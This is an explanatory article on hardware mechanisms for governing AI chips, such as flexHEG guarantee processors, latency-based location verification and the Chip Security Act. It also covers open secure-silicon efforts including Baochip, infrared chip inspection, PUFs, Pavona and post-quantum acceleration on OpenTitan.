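### What OpenTitan and Caliptra would need

Petrie and colleagues suggest building the guarantee processor by extending an open design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, but neither design's threat model suits this use.

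OpenTitan lets the chip's owner sign all the code after the first updatable boot stage, so the owner could delete any flexHEG rules placed there. The rules would have to be in the code that the chip's creator signs, and k of n parties would have to sign that code, since otherwise the creator could rewrite the rules alone. OpenTitan's small processor also couldn't keep up with a modern network card, which handles 800 gigabits a second. The processor could hold the keys and approve updates while a faster circuit examined the data.

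Caliptra's threat model assumes that the chip package stays closed, but a flexHEG owner might well open it. Neither design can detect what the AI chip computes after start-up.

A guarantee processor built on either would therefore need several additions:

- **Tamper detection** that covers the AI chip and its memory as well, and works without outside power.
- **Key protection** that erases the signing key when somebody opens the enclosure. Each device also needs its own secret, because AMD's microcode key showed what happens when every chip shares one.
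- **A reliable clock**, so that the owner can't make a licence last longer.
- **Review** by all sides, including of the finished hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest picking chips at random and comparing scans of them with the published design.

They also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and letting two outvote the third. That would help if one supplier had planted a back door, but they warn that a single compromised processor might still be able to sabotage the chip.

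Repurposing processors that AI servers already contain would be quicker. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly have 10 to 40 small RISC-V cores each, some of which are used in the GPU System Processor. Petrie and colleagues want companies like NVIDIA to publish the designs of such modules. The server's management controller would be easy to replace, but the main data doesn't pass through it. Attackers have also repeatedly bypassed Supermicro's firmware checks on these controllers.

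Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card. It handles the traffic between servers, and a company other than the GPU's maker can supply it. But the data that GPUs in the same rack send each other over NVLink doesn't pass through the card, so it would have to read the GPUs' memory directly. When they wrote, NVIDIA's confidential computing blocked other companies' devices from doing that.

Outside developers could build a working version for an estimated $10 million to $100 million, and deploy it within two to four years if it proved easy to fit to existing servers. If it were built into new AI chips instead, those chips would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones. The target is to add no more than 1% to 2% to costs in typical use. Without dedicated circuits, encryption alone could take up about 3% of an H100's computing power for NVLink traffic and 11% for all traffic to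 and from its memory.

The prototype they mention only measures a chip's power use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as "conceptual" and recommends pursuing two simpler mechanisms in parallel. One is offline licensing. The other, called a fixed set, limits which chips can work together, to stop anyone combining many small groups into a large cluster. It isn't clear whether anyone has since built a complete flexHEG device.

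### Who could misuse it

A guarantee processor can see valuable data and may be able to stop the chip, so hackers would want to take it over. If every data centre used the same design, one flaw could affect them all, as Infineon's did. Petrie and colleagues answer that the guarantee processor would be small, open and easier to audit than a whole GPU. They would also keep the tamper response separate from it, so that nobody could trigger the self-destruct remotely.

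This doesn't rule out remote disabling, because whoever issues expiring licences can stop the chips by not renewing them. Petrie and Aarne consider a basic set of permitted uses that nobody could revoke, perhaps at reduced speed. But then nobody could force owners to patch a security flaw in that basic version.

Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system for controlling AI chips "would have significant potential for abuse". They propose requiring several major states to approve each rule, and point out that a version that only verifies claims would give states no new power to coerce anyone. They add that determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. The approval requirement gives rival powers reasonable protection against each other, but it does much less for small countries, or for citizens whose governments all want the same intrusive rule.

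A guarantee processor also cannot determine whether a user searching for software vulnerabilities means to repair or exploit them, because the search looks the same either way. And a state that makes its own chips can leave the system by making some without guarantee processors.

### Locating a chip by its reply time

Location verification is much simpler and closer to use. A trusted server sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. According to TechSpot, the server estimates the chip's distance from the time this takes, and former engineer Tim Fist says the estimate is accurate enough to identify the country.

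No signal travels more than 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the chip can be at most 1,500 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km from Singapore, can't answer a server in Singapore in less than 30 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up.

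A smuggler could extract the chip's key and put it in a computer near the server. The key also has to be inside the GPU, because otherwise the smuggler could keep the replying component in Singapore and ship the rest to China. A chip that is switched off or disconnected also can't reply, so somebody has to investigate chips that stop replying.

Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the tool could indicate which country a customer's chips are in, but NVIDIA would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

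### The Chip Security Act and the dispute over backdoors

In May 2025, US Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track exported AI chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he and seven other House members introduced that month, dealt with the tracking. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes it as requiring chipmakers to include location technology before export.

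Later versions of the bill require less. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) still required a mechanism "that permits location verification". The text that a House committee passed in March 2026 requires only a way to verify whether chips have been illegally diverted, and the Commerce Department may accept periodic audits of the buyer's site instead of signals from the chip. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, argues in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that audits have to be random or at very short notice, since otherwise the buyer can move things before the auditors arrive. This criticism is fair and also applies to tamper-evident seals.

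The chip industry opposes the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said to him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions.

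NVIDIA's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of the same name, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" all three. The clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It doesn't stop a company from adding one voluntarily. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* finds stronger protection in a draft of the bill, including a ban on features that disable a chip without due process.

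The bill is far more modest than flexHEG, because a signed reply to a ping can't disable a chip, while flexHEG's licences could. But foreign buyers can't easily check that a location feature does nothing else. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and NVIDIA denied that the chip had any backdoors. The industry association warns in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that rushed requirements could undermine trust in American chips.

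Buyers of NVIDIA GPUs already have to trust closed firmware, since the GPU System Processor has access to everything in the GPU. Publishing the location code and letting outsiders test it would answer some of their doubts. It probably wouldn't satisfy Beijing, which objects to the export controls themselves and denounced this bill and two related ones in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

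In May 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA's chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). By then, lawmakers had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the act was in the House's final version of the bill and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. If the final law keeps the one-year deadline from the earlier texts, the Commerce Department will have until about December 2027 to require the first security mechanisms.

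## How chip designers and cryptographers came to work together on open silicon

Mark Davis heads CrossBar, which makes memory for chips, and previously co-founded VIA Telecom, which sold more than 130 million mobile phone chipsets. In a workshop talk summarised by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, he argued that cryptography depends on semiconductors for its root of trust but has to make do with off-the-shelf parts. He wanted the two fields to work together much more closely.

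### Two cultures in one hardware wallet

Davis said in 2022 at the first Silicon Salon, a meeting of chip designers and cryptocurrency wallet makers, that chip designers rarely start a chip for a single group of customers (transcript in diyhpluswiki's *Crossbar at Silicon Salon #1*). Programmers can start a new project whenever they like, but a chip costs so much to develop that a company has to sell it in several markets. Cryptographic protocols also change faster than hardware can follow.

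A hardware wallet is a small device that stores cryptocurrency keys and signs payments. According to Davis, most contain a general-purpose microcontroller like those in household gadgets, and some add a secure element designed for bank cards or SIM cards. Secure elements are shielded, but wallet makers can learn little about how they work. They typically support RSA and the elliptic curve P-256, while Bitcoin uses a different curve, secp256k1.

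Such a secure element can store a Bitcoin key but can't sign with it, so the wallet has to send the key over wires that an attacker can tap to the microcontroller, which has no physical shielding. The microcontroller also runs the screen, so even if the key never left the secure element, an attacker who controlled the microcontroller could show the owner one address and have the secure element sign a payment to another.

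Davis counted about 20 physical defences that secure elements have and ordinary microcontrollers lack. One is a mesh of 64 or 128 tangled wires across the top of the chip, connected to sensors. Anyone drilling through it to reach the circuits will probably break or short a wire. He wanted to extend this protection to the processor that makes the decisions and to give developers proper access to the chip.

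He also wanted to replace flash memory with resistive memory, which CrossBar sells, but there is a technical reason for the change. Flash stores each bit as trapped electrons, and below about 40 nanometres there is too little room for enough of them. CrossBar's resistive memory moves metal ions instead, so it can share a chip with smaller, faster circuits.

### What the Silicon Salons asked for

Blockchain Commons, a not-for-profit that works to give people control of their digital assets, organised the Silicon Salons. Its *Silicon Salon III Notes 2023-01-18* (2023) lists the aims as finding out what wallet companies needed, agreeing on shared specifications, and then writing reference code and tests. The second salon covered secure boot, firmware updates and supply chains, and the third covered which cryptographic calculations should have their own circuits.

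One candidate was multi-party signing, in which several devices sign together and none ever holds the whole key. ECDSA makes this difficult because it multiplies two secrets, and both are split between the devices. With two devices, the product is

`(a1 + a2)(b1 + b2) = a1b1 + a2b2 + a1b2 + a2b1`

The first device knows a1 and b1, and the second knows a2 and b2. Each can calculate one of the first two terms alone, but the last two terms each need a number from each device. Many protocols solve this with Paillier encryption, which allows certain arithmetic on an encrypted number without decrypting it.

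Suppose a1 is 3 and b2 is 4. The first device sends 3 in encrypted form. The second multiplies it by 4, subtracts a random number, say 5, and sends back the result, still encrypted. The first device decrypts it and gets 7. The devices now hold 7 and 5, which add up to the product, 12, and neither has learned the other's secret. (Real protocols use enormous numbers and add proofs that nobody cheated.)

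Sung Hyun Jo of Cramium, a CrossBar subsidiary, timed one of these protocols on a laptop. Creating a key with three or four devices took from several seconds to more than ten, mostly to generate Paillier keys. Signing with five devices took about ten seconds. He expected some secure elements to be at least five times slower than the laptop. Bank card chips don't need a Paillier circuit, so Cramium planned to build one.

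Kavya Sreedhar, a doctoral student at Stanford, presented a circuit for the extended Euclidean algorithm, the calculation that leaked keys in Infineon's library. The circuit can run in constant time when the inputs are secret, or faster when they aren't. She had designed it with Curve25519 in mind because that curve seemed to interest the community. When somebody asked about Bitcoin's curve, she said she wasn't familiar with it. Her circuit can handle other sizes, so the gap was easy to fix, but nobody had noticed it until chip designers and cryptographers met in the same room.

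It isn't clear whether the salons produced the planned specifications, but they brought together people who went on to build a chip. diyhpluswiki's *silicon-salon* lists a talk by CrossBar and one on Precursor, a handheld security device by the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang. By the end of 2022, Huang was advising Cramium.

### Daric and Baochip

Cramium was designing a security chip, known internally as Daric, and wanted advice on making it open. *Towards a More Open Secure Element Chip* (Huang, 2022) describes the negotiation. Cramium planned to use a proprietary ARM processor core. Huang agreed to help if the chip also had a core based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. He worried that wallet developers would otherwise write years of software for ARM and be unable to switch when better open chips arrived.

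Cramium kept the ARM core as well. Manufacturing the design would cost more than $20 million, and ARM's core had already worked in millions of products, whereas the only guarantee for Huang's core was his own work.

Adding a second core cost little, because processors take up only a few percent of such a chip and most of the rest is memory and other circuits. CrossBar sells the chip with the ARM core, and Huang sells the same silicon as the Baochip-1x, with the ARM core switched off and his RISC-V core on. In *Baochip-1x*, Huang calls this hitchhiking and says he raised no venture capital.

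The RTL for everything that computes on data is public. The USB transceiver, the analogue parts and the bus that connects the blocks are closed. Huang compares the closed digital parts to wires because data should pass through them unchanged, and outsiders can test whether it does. But keys may cross the bus, and a rare pattern that no test includes could trigger a back door. Huang accepts that he can't rule this out.

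### A flaw that a reader found

A reader called zach examined the published RTL and commented under Huang's post that CrossBar's AES circuit used an outdated form of masking. Researchers had known since 2005 that this form of masking could leak.

The circuit stores the secret bits x and y as shares, with x = x1 ⊕ x2 and y = y1 ⊕ y2. To multiply x by y, it has to combine four products:

`x1y1 ⊕ x1y2 ⊕ x2y1 ⊕ x2y2`

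A random bit mixed in at the start is supposed to hide the partial results. But signals reach a gate at slightly different times, and if the random bit arrives late, a wire can briefly carry x1y1 ⊕ x1y2, which equals x1y. When x1 is 1, the wire carries the secret y itself, which affects the chip's power use. To prevent this, OpenTitan's AES circuit holds partial results in registers until the signals have settled.

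Davis (2026) replied to criticism of the circuit in *Response to Recent Commentary on the CrossBar SPU*. CrossBar had wanted the circuit for running encrypted programs from external memory. It dropped that feature but left the circuit in, and no current application uses it. Davis added that nobody had demonstrated an attack, and that software could make one harder by varying the chip's clock.

Davis also argued that the chip leaks less because its transistors are so small. Switching a gate takes roughly CV² of energy, where C is its capacitance and V the voltage. For the older chips in the research papers, this gives 15 × 2.5², or about 94 femtojoules. For CrossBar's, it gives 0.5 × 0.8², or 0.32 femtojoules, about 300 times less. That helps, but the chip's other gates also use less energy, so some of the noise hiding the signal shrinks too. Davis doesn't consider the argument decisive, and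 agrees that better masking would have been preferable.

His main defence is good, since an unused circuit can't leak a customer's key, but a developer could easily have started using it. Huang had advised CrossBar on open-source strategy but hadn't reviewed the block. Davis conceded that CrossBar had been late to involve the open-source community, and the factory had already made the chips by the time an informed outsider read the code.

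### Why public source code doesn't identify a chip

Someone who downloads a program can hash the file and compare the hash with the published one. In the talk *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware*, Huang points out that software checks work best just before the program runs, so that nobody can swap the file after the check. Nobody can hash a chip, and someone could replace it at the factory, the packaging plant, a distributor or customs before it reaches the buyer.

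A memory card's label is a poor guide to the chips inside. Huang once dissolved the packages of cards labeled with the same brand and capacity and found very different chips.

Laboratories can inspect chips in far more detail, but using an electron microscope requires removing the layers above the transistors, which destroys the chip. A powerful X-ray method leaves the chip intact but needs a particle accelerator, so the owner would have to send the chip to the laboratory and trust that the same chip came back.

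Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, proposes a way to inspect chips on a finished circuit board. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, and ordinary camera sensors can detect a little of that light. At 1,000 nanometres, a sensor has perhaps a tenth of its peak sensitivity and about a tenth of the light gets through the silicon, so the signal is about a hundredth of its usual strength. A brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds make up for this.

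The user removes the camera's infrared filter and shines the lamp on the back of the chip. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the lowest layer of metal and returns to the camera. This requires a package that leaves the back of the chip exposed. Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x* advertises that the Baochip's package was designed for this kind of imaging.

In one of Huang's images, each pixel covers 1.67 micrometres. A logic gate in a 28-nanometre chip is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so he can recognise blocks of memory and other large structures but not individual gates.

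### What infrared inspection can miss

A secure start-up can clear all the memory visible to software, so that no malicious code survives there. But an attacker could add a few kilobytes of memory that stay hidden until a program sends a secret sequence. Huang (2026) explains in *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* how to look for such memory on the Baochip.

A whole extra memory block would be obvious even in images from a modified hobby camera. Extra width would also be visible, because each added bit needs its own circuit at the edge of the block, and these circuits are large enough to count in sharper images. Extra rows are harder to spot. One of the Baochip's memories stores 1,024 32-bit words, four to a row, in 256 rows, the most that an 8-bit row address can select. A 257th row would need a ninth address bit and more selection circuitry, which would be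 visible if the attacker used the factory's standard memory designs.

Someone inside the factory could make a custom row instead. It would hold only 128 bits, but that is enough for an AES key. Huang thinks an infrared scan would probably detect the custom row in a 22-nanometre chip, though he can't be sure. The attacker would also have to hide the logic that uses it.

| Alteration | Would infrared inspection find it? |
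| --- | --- |
| A different chip under the same label | Yes, if the layout differs |
| An extra block of memory | Yes |
| An extra row of standard design | Probably |
| An extra row customised by the factory | Perhaps |
| One changed logic gate | No |
| Changed doping, the impurities that make transistors work | No, and an electron microscope would miss it too |

Better optics may narrow the gap. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) describes pressing a silicon lens against the back of the chip, but calls the necessary resolution and speed extremely hard to achieve. Huang's sharpest pictures of the Baochip came from a laboratory laser microscope, a machine that costs around $1 million.

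Huang therefore recommends combining infrared inspection with self-tests. A self-test alone is weak, because a malicious circuit can detect the test and return the right answer. But if the answer depends on data the chip accumulated during normal use, the malicious circuit must store that data too. If the test requires enough data, the circuit becomes large enough to see under infrared. Huang estimates that a few bits of data would be enough on a 28-nanometre chip, provided the extra circuitry is all in one place.

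The public RTL also helps testers detect altered chips. They can feed the same random inputs to the real chip and to a simulation and look for differences. They can also run part of the chip at increasing speeds until it fails. Extra circuitry slows the wires it is attached to, so a chip that fails in an unexpected place may have been altered.

### Secrets that the maker never chose

Some designers want a trusted execution environment that doesn't require trust in its maker. The Flashbots forum essay comes from one of the people working on more open hardware. One obstacle is the device secret. A manufacturer that installs it could keep a copy, and anyone with the copy could forge the chip's attestation reports.

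A physical unclonable function (PUF) creates the secret from random differences between transistors. In one common type, the chip switches on a group of memory cells without writing anything to them. Each cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on which of its two halves is slightly stronger. Most cells settle the same way every time, and the chip corrects the few that don't. Nobody chooses the resulting number or can deliberately manufacture a second chip that produces it.

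The buyer still can't tell a PUF from a fake, because a dishonest maker could build a block that looks like one from outside but returns a number the maker has on file. When someone raised PUFs with Huang at the third salon, the answer recorded in the Blockchain Commons notes was that they might become viable if buyers could inspect the silicon themselves to rule out a block that replays recorded answers. According to the notes, resistive memory could also make a PUF unnecessary by simply storing a secret number.

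Inspection at a resolution of several micrometres would make a large fake PUF harder to hide, but it would not help against a few gates that copy the real PUF's output to somewhere the maker can read it. The maker could also record the output during factory testing, unless the chip permanently disables access to it. A PUF only protects a secret in storage. TEE.fail recovered keys while the processor was using them, and would have worked just as well on keys from a PUF.

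A PUF removes only one of several reasons users need to trust the manufacturer. None of Daric, Baochip or Pavona provides a trusted execution environment that users can rely on without trusting the manufacturer.

### Pavona

On 26 May 2026, GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, launched Pavona, a collection of open chip designs. Chipmakers can choose the blocks they need, such as a processor or a random-number generator, and use Pavona's tools to assemble them into a root of trust. Dominic Rizzo of zeroRISC chairs its governing board.

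The Quantum Insider's *GlobalPlatform Launches Pavona* reprints the announcement, which names twelve founding members, including Meta, Qualcomm, Analog Devices, Tenstorrent, the University of Oxford and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. CrossBar and Baochip also joined. Google and lowRISC, which are central to OpenTitan, aren't on the list, so related open designs are now split between Pavona and OpenTitan.

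Members who pay fees sit on the governing board, which funds the project. A separate steering committee makes the technical decisions. GlobalPlatform calls this committee independent, which is true in that the board can't set the roadmap. But paying members can nominate people to the committee, so their fees still give them some influence.

Pavona comes with two reference designs that have gone to a factory. One is a standalone root-of-trust chip, and the other is a block, made in TSMC's 3-nanometre process, for processors assembled from several smaller chips. CrossBar (2026) mentions further designs at 40 nanometres.

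This is good evidence that the designs can be manufactured, but not that customers are using them. Qualcomm describes open hardware as part of its plans, and in their statements, none of the founders names a product on sale that contains Pavona. Tenstorrent's chief executive, Jim Keller, calls the root of trust "certified", but the announcement describes the designs only as ready for certification.

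GlobalPlatform also claims that Pavona is the first open-source silicon platform with production-grade post-quantum cryptography, but Caliptra had published circuits for both ML-DSA and ML-KEM by October 2025. Whether the claim holds may depend on what "production-grade" means, but Pavona is not the only open choice for buyers.

### Making post-quantum cryptography faster

Pavona's post-quantum code grew out of a chance meeting at a conference in 2022. Peter Schwabe, a cryptographer at the Max Planck Institute and one of the inventors of SPHINCS+, met OpenTitan developers there and suggested trying the scheme on their chip, according to *Landing SPHINCS+ on OpenTitan*. After OpenTitan accepted the SPHINCS+ code, but before the ROM was final, the group started work on ML-DSA. It also took on ML-KEM, and the work came to involve zeroRISC, the Max Planck Institute, Academia Sinica in Taiwan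 and Fraunhofer AISEC.

OpenTitan's coprocessor, OTBN, calculates with numbers of 256 bits, while ML-DSA mostly uses numbers of 23 bits and ML-KEM numbers of 12. Abdulrahman, Oberhansl and colleagues, in *Towards ML-KEM & ML-DSA on OpenTitan*, first wrote the fastest software they could for the existing coprocessor and measured where it spent its time. They then made two changes to the hardware:

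1. **A direct connection to the hashing circuit.** Both algorithms do a great deal of hashing with a function called Keccak. OpenTitan already had a Keccak circuit, but the coprocessor couldn't reach it.
2. **Vector instructions.** These treat one 256-bit register as a row of small numbers. Adding two ML-DSA polynomials, which have 256 coefficients each, takes 32 instructions with eight coefficients in each register, instead of 256 instructions with one.

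Together, the changes made various operations six to nine times faster than in the original software. The instructions aren't specific to either algorithm, so programmers could use them for later schemes.

*Improving ML-KEM and ML-DSA on OpenTitan* (Niederhagen and Pham, 2025) replaced a specialised multiplication instruction, which reduced every product to its remainder, with more general ones. Software now does the reduction, and it can often add several products first and reduce the sum once. This saved up to another 17% of the clock cycles.

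### The cost in chip area

Pavona's announcement, published by GlobalPlatform, mentions the speedup and a 36% to 75% increase in maximum clock frequency "at near-zero area cost". The papers give less favorable figures for the whole upgrade.

| Design | Additional area |
| --- | --- |
| Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024 preprint | Under 12% of the coprocessor, under 2% of the chip, plus more data memory |
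| Abdulrahman and colleagues, published version | Under 17% of the coprocessor, under 3% of the chip |
| Niederhagen and Pham | Up to 6% more than the design they improved |
| OpenTitan's own next version | 99% of the coprocessor, four-fifths of it for memory |

The second row comes from the abstract of the 2025 version by Abdulrahman and colleagues. The last row comes from lowRISC's *OpenTitan Big Number (OTBN) Accelerator Hardware Extensions for Post-Quantum Cryptography*, which describes a separate design for OpenTitan's second generation. This design increases the coprocessor's program memory from 8 to 16 KiB and its data memory from 4 to 32 KiB.

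Rizzo gives 32 KB of each for the zeroRISC version. By lowRISC's area estimates, that much extra memory would nearly double the coprocessor's size, even without new instructions. "Near-zero" may be fair for the circuits that raised the clock frequency, but not for everything a chip needs to run these algorithms.

Protection against power analysis also takes time. ML-DSA's lattice calculations work best when the secret is split into shares that add up to it, while its hashing works best with shares that combine by exclusive-or. For example, the secret 5 could be split into 12 and 10, since 12 + 10 ≡ 5 (mod 17), or into 6 and 3, since 6 ⊕ 3 = 5. The chip has to convert between the two forms without calculating the secret.

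lowRISC found that masking ML-DSA purely in software made it about 100 times slower. A dedicated conversion circuit cuts the penalty to less than 30%, and adds 9% to the coprocessor's area. lowRISC's *A Side-Channel-Hardened Hardware-Accelerated Implementation of ML-DSA in OpenTitan* reports that engineers have formally verified this circuit. The sixfold to ninefold speedup, by contrast, compares two versions without this masking, so a chip that needs protection can't expect to keep all of it from those two changes alone.

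### Bringing cryptographers in before manufacture

The post-quantum work went well partly because the cryptographers joined while the design could still change. Schwabe suggested SPHINCS+ before the ROM was final. The academics published papers, and zeroRISC's engineers did the testing and refinement beyond what was needed for publication. Rizzo estimates that his company would have needed five times the people and time to do the work alone. His estimate is rough and he promotes open silicon, but the collaboration did produce several peer-reviewed papers and working code.

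OpenTitan's developers also weighed the benefits and drawbacks of each proposed circuit, and the project approved the plan, before they started most of the implementation. CrossBar's AES circuit shows why early review matters. A reader could identify the circuit's problem from public code and published papers, so a cryptographer reviewing the same code before manufacture could have found it too.

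It also seems wise to put general arithmetic in hardware and the algorithm in software where possible. Jo planned something similar for Cramium's chip, whose protected circuits would offer small operations that developers could combine into new protocols. This approach is slower than a circuit built for one algorithm, but wallet makers wouldn't have to wait for a new chip each time a protocol changed.

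### Money, factory secrets and certificates

The Baochip was affordable only because it shared silicon with a chip that CrossBar was already paying for. The crowdfunding campaign for its evaluation board raised $37,038, while Huang had expected the original chip to cost $20 million or more. Start-ups have another reason to keep designs closed, because most hope a larger company will buy them. Huang notes that it is harder to get a high price for a design that anyone can download.

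Chip factories also restrict what designers can publish. To lay out a chip, designers need the factory's process design kit, which describes its transistors and the rules for placing them. TSMC's kit for 22 nanometres is confidential, so CrossBar can't publish the final layout. Open kits existed for older processes of 90 to 180 nanometres when Huang advised Cramium, but he calculated that moving to one could enlarge a chip from 16 to 400 square millimetres, at about 20 times the cost. He now thinks competitive chips that are completely open could be more than a decade away.

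Certification may penalise openness. Like the researchers who found ROCA, Huang objects that Common Criteria scoring rewards secrecy. Banks and governments insist on certificates, so a vendor that opens its design to public inspection can lose its largest customers. GlobalPlatform's experience with certified products could help Pavona, but this will not be clear until a chip built from Pavona goes through certification.

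An open project that makes no chips still has to pay for computers, testing and people to review contributions. Rizzo says maintainers are typically hard-working volunteers. Quantum Computing Report's *GlobalPlatform Launches Pavona Open Silicon Distribution Featuring Production-Grade Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists Pavona's top membership fee as $80,000. If all twelve founders paid that, Pavona would have $960,000, about a twentieth of the cost of manufacturing a chip like Daric. Pavona can maintain designs on that budget, but its members will have to pay to have the chips made.
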